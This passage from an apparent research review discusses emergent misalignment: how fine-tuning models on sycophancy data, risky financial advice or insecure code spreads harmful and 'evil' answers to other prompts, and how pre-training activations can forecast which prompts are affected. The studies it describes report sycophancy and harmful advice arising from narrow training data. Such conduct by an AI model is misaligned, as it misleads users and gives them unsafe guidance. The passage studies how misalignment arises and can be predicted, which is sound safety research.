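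The importance of the task might explain why sycophancy spread so completely. All of Mukherjee's sycophancy data came from one source, and in the published examples the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the other topics use the same format, every test prompt involves the same task as the training data. The unsafe-advice tests were more varied, since the training questions came from an earlier study and Qwen2.5-14B wrote the questions for four of the six topics. The two traits may therefore have spread differently partly because of how the prompts were written. Testing sycophancy on essays or code reviews would help separate the two explanations.

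### Predicting individual prompts

Even within one topic and one task, some prompts bring out much more misalignment than others. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt leaves for a harmful but coherent answer. Prompts with more room, such as open questions about a risky financial decision, tended to produce more misalignment after fine-tuning. A forecast based on activations has to do more than identify such prompts.

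In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues made such a forecast from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question, and judge models scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

For the forecast, they ran only the prompts through the original model and took the last-layer activations. They projected each activation onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They then fit a Lasso regression, which sets many of its weights to zero, to predict each question's average score after fine-tuning. The table gives results for questions held out from the regression, using the activation at the prompt's last token.

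| Fine-tuning data and test questions | $R^2$ | Error when guessing the average | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, 1,414 everyday questions | 0.39 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Financial advice, 320 questions about harmful subjects | 0.49 | 24.1 | 17.1 |
| Insecure code, the same 320 questions | 0.38 | 24.0 | 18.6 |

Averaging the activations over the whole prompt gave $R^2$ values from 0.22 to 0.52. The researchers also shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, and none of the shuffled versions did as well as the real data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Activations from the pretrained model gave similar results, so the model already had much of the useful information before it learned to act as an assistant.

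The pretrained model's harmfulness scores on each question correlated with the later scores at only about 0.30 on average, which accounts for 9% of the variation, so the forecast doesn't simply repeat them. But the shuffling test can't rule out that the regression found prompts on which models shift easily under any training, as Nadaf observed with insecure and educational code. A useful control would be to fit the regression on models trained on financial advice and test it on a model trained on harmless data. Because the directions were random, the result also isn't evidence about trait directions in particular.

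In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues asked whether test prompts that resemble the training prompts change in the same way. They measured how much of each test prompt's original activation lay within the main directions of the training prompts, and compared this overlap with how closely the prompt's shift during fine-tuning matched the shifts on the training prompts. At layer 32, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts matched, compared with 3% when they replaced the training directions with random ones. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The result is strong for the middle of the model, but the overlap predicts changes in activations rather than in answers.

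Li and colleagues used only the original model's activations to predict which prompts would draw evil answers after fine-tuning. They averaged the activations on the training prompts, then measured the distance of each of 822 test prompts from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more evil answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. It was −0.07 in the original models, so the nearby prompts weren't just the ones that already drew evil answers. Kwon and colleagues found a similar relation after inoculation when they compared system prompts with the training context.

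A correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts evil answers to a single prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If all the remaining scatter were independent noise, the correlation for single prompts would be only about −0.2. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though the relation held across many layers. Open-endedness may explain part of the correlation, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets. It can't explain all of it, because those prompts did not lie closer to insecure code, where distance still predicted evil answers.

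Distance also doesn't depend on the training answers. Good and bad medical advice given to the same questions would produce identical distances, so it can help predict where fine-tuning will have an effect but not what the effect will be. Projection difference depends on the answers but not on the test prompt. A forecast that weighted projection difference by the distance of each test prompt would use both, and it could be computed before training.

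Such a forecast would still be unreliable for small changes of wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens to them, misalignment changed considerably. Distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but it can only be fitted after fine-tuning.
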